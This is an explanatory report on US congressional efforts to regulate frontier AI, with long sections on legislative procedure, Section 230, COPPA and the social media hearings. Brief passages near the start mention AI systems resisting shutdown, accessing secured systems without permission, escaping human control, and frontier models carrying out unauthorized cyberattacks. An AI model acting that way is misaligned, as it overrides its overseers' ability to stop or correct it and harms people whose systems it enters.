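# The US Congress and frontier AI risk: what lawmakers have said and what they have passed

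## How Congress makes technology law

The United States has no federal law that sets safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. As of early December 2026, many members of Congress have voiced alarm about these models, and members have written dozens of AI bills. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas belong in a final law or whether it should override state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. President Donald Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

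Between 2017 and May 2025, members of Congress introduced hundreds of bills containing the words "artificial intelligence", and fewer than 30 became law, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. None of those laws gave an agency broad power over how companies develop or use AI. A low count is normal for Congress, whose committees receive far more bills on any subject than they can take up, so the number alone is weak evidence of what members think of AI.

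### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Lawmakers often define the category by the number of computing operations used to train a model. A California safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024 used thresholds of computing power and cost. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would instead scale a company's duties to what its system can do.

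Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Bills do not always follow that usage. In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, which would include AGI. It also covered systems capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The criteria in the bill itself include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities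 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Today's frontier models already write their developers' code and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, so the ban could reach systems close to current ones, depending on how those criteria combine.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems. Some members of Congress want companies to disclose it and submit to audits, and others want to forbid it.

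Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Under floor preemption, the federal law overrides only weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in place. This distinction matters in AI policy because several states have passed their own safety laws while Congress has not.

### The route of one bill

A House member needs no one's permission to introduce a bill requiring every company that trains a frontier model to test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents to a federal agency. Lawyers in the House's Legislative Counsel office help draft the statutory language, and the member writes to colleagues asking them to cosponsor the bill, since a list of names suggests support. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* explains that the bill then stays pending until the two-year Congress ends. Every bill now before Congress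 will lapse when the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the steps that follow and warns that many bills skip some of them. The Speaker, who leads the House majority, refers the bill to every committee with authority over some part of it. In practice, the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, chooses the committees. One becomes the "primary" committee and takes the lead.

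The committee chair, always a member of the majority party, is the first person who can stop the AI bill, and can do so by not acting on it. The chair decides which bills get a hearing, where invited witnesses discuss the proposal, and which get a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it. The Speaker may set deadlines for the other committees but rarely sets one for the primary committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. If the chair calls a markup, a majority of the committee can still vote the bill down, but chairs seldom schedule a markup unless they expect to win.

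After a committee approves the AI bill, it goes on a calendar, but a vote is not guaranteed. The majority's leaders largely decide what the House votes on. They can bring the bill up under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments. It then needs two-thirds of the members voting, so a united minority party can usually defeat it. Otherwise, the leaders ask the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of 13 seats, to write terms of debate for the bill. The House votes on those terms first, and the bill then needs only a simple majority.

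In the Senate, the bill usually goes only to the committee responsible for its main subject, and that committee's chair can shelve it, as a House chair can. Getting it to the floor is harder than in the House. The majority leader can ask all 100 senators to agree to take it up, but a senator can place a "hold" on the bill by telling the leader in advance that they object. To take up the bill despite a hold, the leader must move to proceed to it, and opponents can filibuster that motion.

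The filibuster is the practice under which most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote. It exists because the Senate's rules set almost no limit on debate and give a simple majority no way to end it. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes cloture, the process for ending debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it on the second day of session afterwards. If 60 senators agree, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Opponents can force this sequence on both the motion to proceed and the bill itself, so even a losing side can use up days of floor time. Often the threat of a filibuster is enough to stop or weaken an AI bill, because the majority leader may decide it is not worth the time, or its sponsors may water it down to win over the senators they lack.

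Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes needed for cloture, if they all vote together. Some bills do get enough votes. In a count made during the 2021–2022 Congress, Pew Research Center found that 13 of the 29 bills that had faced at least one cloture vote had become law.

Suppose the Senate passes the AI bill but removes the duty to report incidents. The two chambers must then agree on identical text. They can send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of members from both chambers. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must accept the committee's compromise. Either chamber can then reject the compromise but not amend it, and senators can filibuster it again.

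The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the bill's return. In that case the bill dies by pocket veto, which the federal government's public guide *How laws are made* (2025) notes Congress cannot override. Overriding an ordinary veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes). Overrides are rare, so sponsors generally have to satisfy the president before the final vote. In the next Congress, overriding a Trump veto of an AI bill would take at least 11 Republican senators, even with every Democrat in favor.

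### Shortcuts

Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless a senator objects. The Senate used it in 2025 for the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. The procedure suits measures that no senator wants to oppose openly, but a bill that puts duties on some of the country's richest companies can easily draw an objection.

Members of Congress attach other measures to must-pass bills, such as the yearly defense bill. Nearly half of the AI laws that the Congressional Research Service counted were provisions inside spending or defense bills. The service considers the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which was part of a defense bill, arguably the most expansive of these. The act created a coordinating office and an advisory committee and directed federal research, but it did not regulate private developers.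 *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defense bill of December 2025 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A measure attached to a larger bill avoids its own floor fight, but its fate depends on the few people who negotiate that bill, any of whom may want it removed.

Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, is an exception to the Senate's 60-vote threshold for ending debate. The majority does not need 60 votes when a statute already limits the time for debate, as Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster* explains. However, the Byrd Rule lets senators strike provisions that have no budgetary effect, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. Testing and reporting duties for AI companies would have trouble meeting that requirement. Republican senators nonetheless tried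 in 2025 to use reconciliation for a moratorium (a ban for a fixed time) on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026).

### Why so many committees have a claim on AI

The House assigns subjects to committees through a rule drawn mostly from 19th- and 20th-century precedents that Congress codified in 1946. Government did less then, and its policies were less entangled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* (2014). The rule names broad subjects, such as consumer protection and the courts, and AI touches most of them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a guide for staff called *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). Its May 2026 edition listed 15 committees with a stake in AI, eight in the Senate and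 seven in the House.

In the House, the Science Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that writes technical standards for AI. Energy and Commerce covers consumer protection, Judiciary covers copyright and the federal courts, and Homeland Security covers the government's cybersecurity agency. The two chambers divide the subject differently. Export controls on AI chips, for example, belong to Foreign Affairs in the House and to the Banking Committee in the Senate.

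A wide-ranging bill needs the cooperation of many committee chairs. In June 2026 Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reports, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee approved its share in July. By mid-September none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act, which contained the safety rules for frontier models, had not had a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

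Chairs guard these claims because handling one bill can give a committee control over later ones. When the House refers a bill to a committee, even by mistake, the referral becomes a precedent for later bills of the same type, and amendments to an enacted law normally return to the committee that wrote it. The first committee to produce a major AI law could therefore expect to handle the subject for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a House chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying that month against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction.

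A congressional committee can hold a hearing on AI much more easily than it can gain the power to write AI law. House rules separate a committee's authority to report bills from its authority to investigate, and some committees interpret their investigative authority very broadly. Congress can therefore hold many hearings on AI while producing very little legislation.

### Evidence of what members think

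A private remark reported by someone else is the weakest evidence of a member's view of AI. Members may speak more frankly behind closed doors, as the Senate's nine AI forums in 2023 were held. But a secondhand account depends on the memory and motives of the person giving it, and outsiders can rarely check it. At best, it suggests a worry that the member does not voice in public, without establishing how strong that worry is or how many colleagues share it.

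The wording and date of a public remark, at least, are certain. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", as the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reported. The remark shows that Crane was willing to raise the possibility in front of colleagues and reporters, but not how likely he thinks it is or what law, if any, he would support. Public remarks also commit members to little, and members fit them to their audience.

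Letters add a list of names and usually a specific request. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Their signatures put them on record as wanting action soon, but do not show which safeguards each signer wanted. The letter was also partly a campaign document, since members of one party sent it to the other party's leader seven weeks before an election.

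Sponsoring a bill commits a member to specific text, including definitions, penalties and an agency in charge. Sponsorship is therefore much better evidence of what the member wants, but only for that version of the bill. Obernolte and Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act together, but when Trahan reworked it in November 2026, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, Lau and colleagues report. Sponsors also know that most bills never pass, so a member can propose a strict bill without expecting any company to have to obey it. By February 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced 145 AI bills and passed one, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*.

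Recorded votes are the strongest evidence of lawmakers' positions, because they have consequences and because they include members who would rather have kept quiet. But a vote for a defense bill is weak evidence of support for any one AI clause inside it, and voice votes and unanimous consent leave no record of individual positions. Roll calls also don't record members' reasons. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws included senators who feared AI, senators who were defending their states' powers, and perhaps some who saw that the proposal was already lost. As of September 2026, the House had produced even less evidence of members' positions on safety rules for frontier models. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena.

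## 1995 to 2017: internet laws written before social media

Members of Congress who argue about AI often cite the internet laws of the 1990s, some as a model and others as a mistake not to repeat. The best known is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Supporters call it the bedrock of free expression online, and detractors blame it for disinformation that damages democracy and public health, according to *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996* (Feira, Fox and colleagues, 2022). Its sponsors wanted to solve a narrower problem, which was that two courts in New York had made it legally risky for an online service to delete offensive posts.

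### Why moderation was a legal risk

American libel law treats publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints someone else's libel is as liable as the author. A bookstore or newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. Early online services did not clearly fit either description.

*Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (Leisure, 1991) was a libel suit over a newsletter that another company uploaded to CompuServe, one of the first online services. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before subscribers could read it. Leisure, a federal trial judge, ruled that CompuServe was not liable because it had no more editorial control than a library or newsstand and could not reasonably have known about the allegedly libelous statements.

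Prodigy, a CompuServe competitor, advertised itself as a family service. It screened messages with software, and its "board leaders" removed posts that broke its guidelines. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, an investment bank, and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud. The bank sued Prodigy for libel. In May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, which despite its name is a trial court, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. According to the text of the opinion at Issues in Internet Law, Ain agreed with the CompuServe ruling that bulletin boards are generally like bookstores, but held that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to control content had exposed it to greater liability.

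The ruling only allowed the case to go to trial on whether the posts were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care, as the MediaLawLetter (1995) reported. Prodigy apologized and the bank dropped its suit before trial, according to press headlines collected by the Digital Media Law Project. Porush and the bank's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

Neither decision bound courts elsewhere, but together they gave online services a reason to stop moderating. A company that read nothing could expect to be treated like a newsstand, while one that deleted obscenity might be liable for every message it missed. Prodigy was carrying more than 60,000 messages a day.

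### The Cox-Wyden amendment

In the summer of 1995, Congress was rewriting telecommunications law, and many members wanted the new law to deal with online pornography. In June the Senate voted 84 to 16 for an amendment by Sen. James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over computer networks. Two House members, Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed relying on filtering technology instead. The Los Angeles Times (1995) contrasted their plan with the Senate's, under which people who originated indecent messages would face prosecution.

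The House debated their amendment on August 4. According to the Congressional Record (1995), Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward" because it penalized the companies best placed to help parents. He also warned against creating a "Federal Computer Commission". Wyden brought filtering software to the floor to show that parents could already buy it. No member claimed the ten minutes reserved for opponents, so Wyden used them to let more supporters speak. The amendment passed 420 to 4.

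Members clearly wanted online services to be free to remove offensive posts. The vote is much weaker evidence that they preferred this approach to criminal penalties, because earlier the same day the House had adopted a package of amendments with its own online speech crimes (ACLU, *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment*, 1995). Nearly all the debate was about children and pornography.

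The amendment also stated that nothing in the bill gave the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, any authority over the internet. Rep. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported the amendment but worried about this clause because telephone, cable and internet services might converge and Congress might want to revisit the question. House and Senate negotiators later removed the clause, according to Brannon and Holmes (2024) in *Section 230*, their legal history for the Congressional Research Service. Section 230 therefore never barred Congress from creating a federal regulator for online services.

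The negotiators kept both the indecency offenses and the Cox-Wyden liability shield in the final telecommunications bill. On February 1, 1996, the House passed it by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. President Bill Clinton signed it a week later.

### What the two clauses do

Under the first clause, Section 230(c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Brannon and Holmes explain that a claim fails under this clause if the defendant is a provider or user of such a service, the claim would hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. Courts have read "interactive computer service" broadly enough to include Google, Amazon, web hosts and public libraries.

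The second clause, Section 230(c)(2), protects services that remove posts. A service is not liable for acting in good faith to restrict material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The clause also covers companies that supply filtering tools. Courts have often applied the first clause to removals too, and defendants have good reason to prefer it because it does not require them to show good faith.

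The shield does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. It also does not protect a company from claims over content that the company is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing. The person who wrote a libelous post remains liable for it.

### How two court decisions changed the bargain

On June 26, 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the law's indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (Supreme Court, 1997). All nine justices agreed that the provisions violated the First Amendment at least in part. The law did not define "indecent", and it suppressed speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The justices also noted that Congress had made no detailed findings and held no hearings on the problems the provisions raised. The ban on obscene material survived, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity.

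The decision left Section 230 in place. Members had voted for criminal penalties and a liability shield in one package, and what remained was mostly the shield.

Five months later a federal appeals court decided how broadly the shield applied. The case began in April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, when an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with slogans mocking the attack. The ad told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle phone number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts. He ran a business from home on that number and could not change it. AOL agreed to remove the first post, but new ones kept appearing. By the end of the month Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, including death threats.

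Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly. He conceded that Section 230 protected AOL as a publisher but argued that the law left distributors' older liability intact, so AOL became responsible once it knew about the posts. Writing for a unanimous court in *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument because a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the word "publisher" in the statute covered both. Wilkinson also predicted that if services were liable after notice, one receiving thousands of complaints could not investigate each of them and would delete whatever anyone complained about. He expected that it would also avoid looking for bad posts, since finding them would count as knowledge.

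Other appeals courts largely followed *Zeran*, and it remains the most contested step in the history of the shield. One legal critique, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, argues that Wilkinson found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision that Congress had written to encourage screening. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas also suggested that Congress may never have meant to end distributor liability. The House debate gives the critics some support, since no speaker discussed a service that knew about a harmful post and left it up. However, Congress did not correct the courts when it had the chance. In October 1998 it passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects services from copyright damages only if they remove infringing material after a proper notice. Members therefore knew how to write a notice rule, but they did not write one for people in Zeran's position.

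### Self-regulation and its first exception

The Clinton White House also favored light regulation. On July 1, 1997, it published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy drafted under the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead". The administration wanted governments to avoid new regulations and taxes on internet commerce and to keep any necessary rules simple and predictable. It asked companies to write and enforce their own privacy codes and warned that it would reconsider this approach if they failed.

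They soon failed where children were concerned. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's consumer protection agency, reported to Congress on a survey of about 1,400 websites. Of the 212 children's sites it examined, 89 percent collected personal information from children, and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it.

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) four months later, as part of a must-pass spending bill that Clinton signed on October 21, 1998. The law covers websites aimed at children under 13 and any other site with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. Those sites must explain what they collect, get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it, and let parents see the information and stop its further use. They also may not require a child to disclose more than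 an activity needs. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the law, but parents cannot sue under it. States may not impose conflicting liability.

The bill's original text would also have given the parents of 13- to 16-year-olds notice and a chance to stop the collection of data. Civil liberties groups objected that this could keep teenagers from seeking information on sensitive subjects, and the sponsors dropped the provision. The age cutoff of 13 was a compromise about data collection. Congress had not studied at what age a child could safely use a social network, because few existed.

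The same spending bill contained the Internet Tax Freedom Act, again sponsored by Cox and Wyden, who was by then a senator. It barred states and localities for three years from putting new taxes on internet access and from taxing online commerce more heavily than other commerce. States that already taxed access could continue. Ordinary sales taxes still applied to online purchases, although states had trouble collecting them from distant sellers. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws cited the act as a precedent, but it was much narrower than their proposal because it left states free to regulate internet companies in other ways.

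Websites continued to regulate themselves on adults' privacy. By 2000 most commercial sites had posted some kind of privacy statement, but the FTC found that only 20 percent of a random sample of busy sites even partly met its four basic standards of notice, choice, access and security. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 in May 2000 to ask Congress for a general online privacy law. Congress did not pass one, and the next FTC chairman withdrew the request in 2001.

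### Congress closes its technology office

In the same period Congress gave up its main source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, chose its projects. By the 1990s the office had a staff of around 140 and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. It published some 750 studies, on subjects including lie detectors, missile defense and computer security. Its reports usually compared policy options without recommending one.

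Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut government, starting with Congress. Opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment argued that its studies took too long and that other agencies and outside experts could do the same work. Some conservatives also remembered its skeptical reports on President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. The House voted in June 1995 to save a smaller version of the office, but the final spending bill gave it only enough money to shut down. It closed on September 29, 1995.

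Nothing replaced OTA for several years. The Congressional Research Service continued to answer members' questions, and the National Academies, a private scientific body, wrote studies when Congress or an agency paid for them. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, began a small number of technology assessments. It set up a science and technology team in 2019. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

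A misused statistic from 1995 shows why members might have wanted such help. On June 26, Sen. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, told the Senate that 83.5 percent of the photographs on the internet were pornographic (Congressional Record, 1995). The number came from a study by a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate and described images in certain online discussion groups, not the internet as a whole. Yet OTA was still open that month, and the Senate had passed the Exon amendment without holding a hearing on it. Expert staff could have corrected the number only if members had asked them before voting, so OTA's closure explains just part of what went wrong in later technology policy.

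### Old laws, new companies

Facebook began in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. Section 230 covered all three from the start because they published what users wrote or filmed. Judges had to apply a law about bulletin boards to companies that ranked and recommended posts for hundreds of millions of people.

Courts usually ruled for the companies. In 2008 an appeals court dismissed a suit against MySpace, an early social network, by a girl who was sexually assaulted by an older teenager she had met on the site. Her lawyers argued that MySpace should have had basic safety features for minors, but the judges held that this still amounted to blaming the site for publishing the pair's messages. In 2014 another appeals court dismissed a claim that Facebook had been too slow to remove a threatening page. In 2019 a third court held that Section 230 protected Facebook from suits over terrorist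 attacks that its users had allegedly encouraged and coordinated. Judge Robert Katzmann, who disagreed with part of that ruling, wrote that the immunity now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996".

COPPA also affected the new companies in a way its sponsors had not planned. Facebook barred children under 13, which spared it from having to get parents' consent, and it generally relied on the birth date a user typed in. The law covered a general-audience site only if it had "actual knowledge" that a user was under 13, so such sites had little reason to check. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reported a survey of about 1,000 American parents. More than half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, and many had helped to create it.

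Congress did little about any of this before 2018. In 2006 the House voted 410 to 15 for the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have made schools and libraries block minors' access to social networks and chat sites. Seltzer (2006), in *Internet Law 2006*, presented the bill to law students as an open question while it was before the Senate, which never voted on it. A 2008 law required schools that received federal internet subsidies to teach students about safe behavior on social networks, but it put no duties on the networks. In 2010 Congress extended the reach of Section 230 by barring American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments against online services that the section would have protected at home.

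The main federal check on social media companies in these years was therefore the FTC, which used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In 2011, for example, it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook agreed to regular outside privacy audits for 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* (2019) described the result as "a mostly self-policing industry".

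### Did the light touch work?

The argument that these laws built the American internet industry rests mainly on lawsuits ending before trial. Brannon and Holmes cite a study of Section 230's first 13 years in which nearly all the federal decisions came before trial. Ending a lawsuit early matters most to a small company, which could go bankrupt fighting a long libel case even if it won. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, Chander (2014) compares the United States with Europe and Asia, where web companies faced more liability over copyright and privacy, and concludes that American law was a major reason American companies fared better.

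The comparison cannot separate the law's effect from that of other American advantages, such as a large single market and plentiful venture capital. The internet was also growing quickly before Section 230 existed. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Reno* records that the number of host computers rose from about 300 in 1981 to 9.4 million in 1996. Section 230 probably did little for online stores or software companies. It is hard to imagine YouTube or Facebook growing as they did if they had been liable for each user's post, though they might have survived a rule like the one for copyright, under which YouTube also grew.

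Critics of the light touch can point to people whom the courts turned away, such as Zeran and a man whose former boyfriend used the dating app Grindr to run a harassment campaign against him. The man argued that Grindr should have had features to stop the harassment, but an appeals court dismissed his claims in 2019. Defenders answer that the harasser, not the service, should be liable. *Section 230* (2025), a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes the law as embodying the principle that people are responsible for their own statements. Holding the speaker responsible does little for victims when the speaker is anonymous or has no money.

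Suits against platforms also faced obstacles besides Section 230. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a suit against Twitter over a terrorist attack without relying on Section 230, because the plaintiffs had no valid claim under the antiterrorism law they cited. Even if Congress repealed Section 230, platforms could still use the First Amendment as a defense in some cases. Courts have allowed certain suits despite Section 230. In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, since the company could have fixed the feature without changing what users posted. For harms such as excessive data collection, the lack of a general federal privacy law was a larger gap than Section 230.

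Some scholars looked for a rule between immunity and full liability. Citron and Wittes (2017), in *The Internet Will Not Break*, proposed keeping immunity only for services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about. But under such a rule, a small company would not know whether its steps were reasonable until a court ruled, perhaps after an expensive trial.

Congress began to reconsider Section 230 because of Backpage, a classified advertising site. Three young women sued the site, saying that traffickers had used its ads to sell them for sex when they were minors. In 2016 an appeals court held that Section 230 barred their claims, and the judges wrote that any remedy would have to come from legislation. Two years later, Congress passed the first law to narrow Section 230's protection.

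## 2018 to 2026: social media hearings and the few laws that followed

President Trump signed that law, usually called FOSTA, on April 11, 2018. That same day, a House committee questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who had testified before two Senate committees the day before. Over the next eight years, members of both parties repeatedly questioned technology executives and promised to legislate. Congress passed a few narrow laws, most of them about sexual exploitation or foreign ownership, but no general privacy law and no broad safety rules for children on social media.

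### Zuckerberg in Congress

The hearings followed a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that Trump's 2016 campaign had hired, according to PBS. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had made a personality quiz that about 300,000 Facebook users installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends too, so Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people and sold it to the firm. Facebook found out in 2015 and demanded that Kogan and the firm delete the data, but it did not warn the people affected.

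The official record of the first hearing, the Senate Commerce and Judiciary Committees' *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2019), is hundreds of pages long. The two committees had 44 members, who each got five minutes for questions and no second round. They asked about privacy, Russian propaganda, hate speech in Myanmar, and whether Facebook was a monopoly.

Many people remember the hearing for an exchange between Zuckerberg and Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Utah Republican. Hatch asked how Facebook could sustain a business whose users did not pay, and Zuckerberg answered, "Senator, we run ads." Hatch was probably leading him to a point about disclosure. He had just told the room that free websites "extract value in some other way" and that he saw nothing wrong with this. The question also appears in his prepared remarks, which Vote Smart's *In Facebook Hearing,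 Hatch Calls for Thoughtful Discussion About Transparency* reproduces. The clip is therefore poor evidence that senators did not understand the internet, though it spread as proof of that.

Other senators did get details wrong. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke of "e-mailing" within WhatsApp, a messaging app. But he was asking a sensible question about whether software could use a private message about a film to choose an advertisement without any person reading it.

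Zuckerberg also lacked answers to some questions. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether Facebook could track people's browsing after they logged off, and Zuckerberg said his staff would follow up. The company's written reply explained that its servers log visits to other websites that carry Facebook's buttons, and that it can use those records to personalize what its users see, whether or not they are logged in. Near the end of the afternoon, Kamala Harris, a California Democrat, read out a list of questions he had not answered. Facebook later said the House and Senate committees had sent it more than 2,000 written questions. Each senator had only five minutes, so even a well-informed one had little chance to press a witness who promised to reply later.

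Zuckerberg told Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, that Facebook would work with Congress on privacy laws even if those laws forced it to change its business model. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked him to submit proposed regulations, and he agreed. In its written follow-up, Facebook proposed no regulations and offered only to comment on other people's proposals. Zuckerberg also endorsed the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended the disclosure rules for political ads on television and radio to the internet. Facebook began labeling political ads that year, but Congress never passed the bill.

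Senators also threatened regulation. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that his colleagues' willingness to let technology companies regulate themselves might be ending. According to AdExchanger, Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, said that Congress would have to fix invasions of privacy if the companies could not or would not. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, predicted "a whole bunch of bills" to regulate Facebook and told Zuckerberg, "It is up to you whether they pass or not."

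The next day's transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Facebook* (2018), contains a more accurate forecast. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, described a cycle in which reporters expose a company's misuse of data, the company apologizes, Congress holds a hearing, "and then nothing happens." He blamed the Republicans who controlled both chambers. Democrats have since controlled each chamber for four years, but Congress has not passed the privacy law he wanted. The main federal penalty for the scandal came from the FTC, which fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its earlier privacy settlement.

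### From privacy to children

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave members the company's own research, which they had not gotten from Zuckerberg's appearances. She had copied thousands of internal documents, some of them about Instagram's effect on how teenage girls felt about their bodies. She testified before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on October 5, 2021, and said in her *Opening Statement to Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation* (2021) that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, and weaken our democracy."

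Frances Haugen suggested removing Section 230's protection from companies' decisions about how their algorithms promote content, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook Hearing*. Companies would stay immune for hosting a post but not necessarily for promoting it in millions of feeds. Senator John Thune said, "let's get to work." The hearing helped produce the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, introduced four months later.

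On January 31, 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the heads of Meta (formerly Facebook), TikTok, Snap, X and Discord about the sexual exploitation of children. Parents in the audience held photographs of children they had lost. Graham told the executives they had blood on their hands. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pressed Zuckerberg to apologize to the families. Zuckerberg stood, faced them and said he was sorry for what they had been through.

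The committee needed little persuading, since it had approved a group of child safety bills the year before. One of them, the REPORT Act, became law in May 2024. It requires platforms to report suspected child sex trafficking and enticement, as well as the abuse images they already had to report, and to keep the evidence longer. More demanding bills stalled. In November 2026 Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who retires in January 2027, were still trying to pass one that would let more victims sue platforms that had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated their abuse. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the bill was part of a planned amendment to the yearly defense bill.

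### Two privacy bills

Members of both parties have said for years that they want a federal privacy law, but they disagree about whether it should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break it. Businesses and most Republicans have wanted a single national standard that government agencies enforce. Many Democrats have wanted the law to leave stricter state laws in place, an approach called floor preemption, and to allow private lawsuits, because they doubt that agencies have enough staff or will to police the whole economy.

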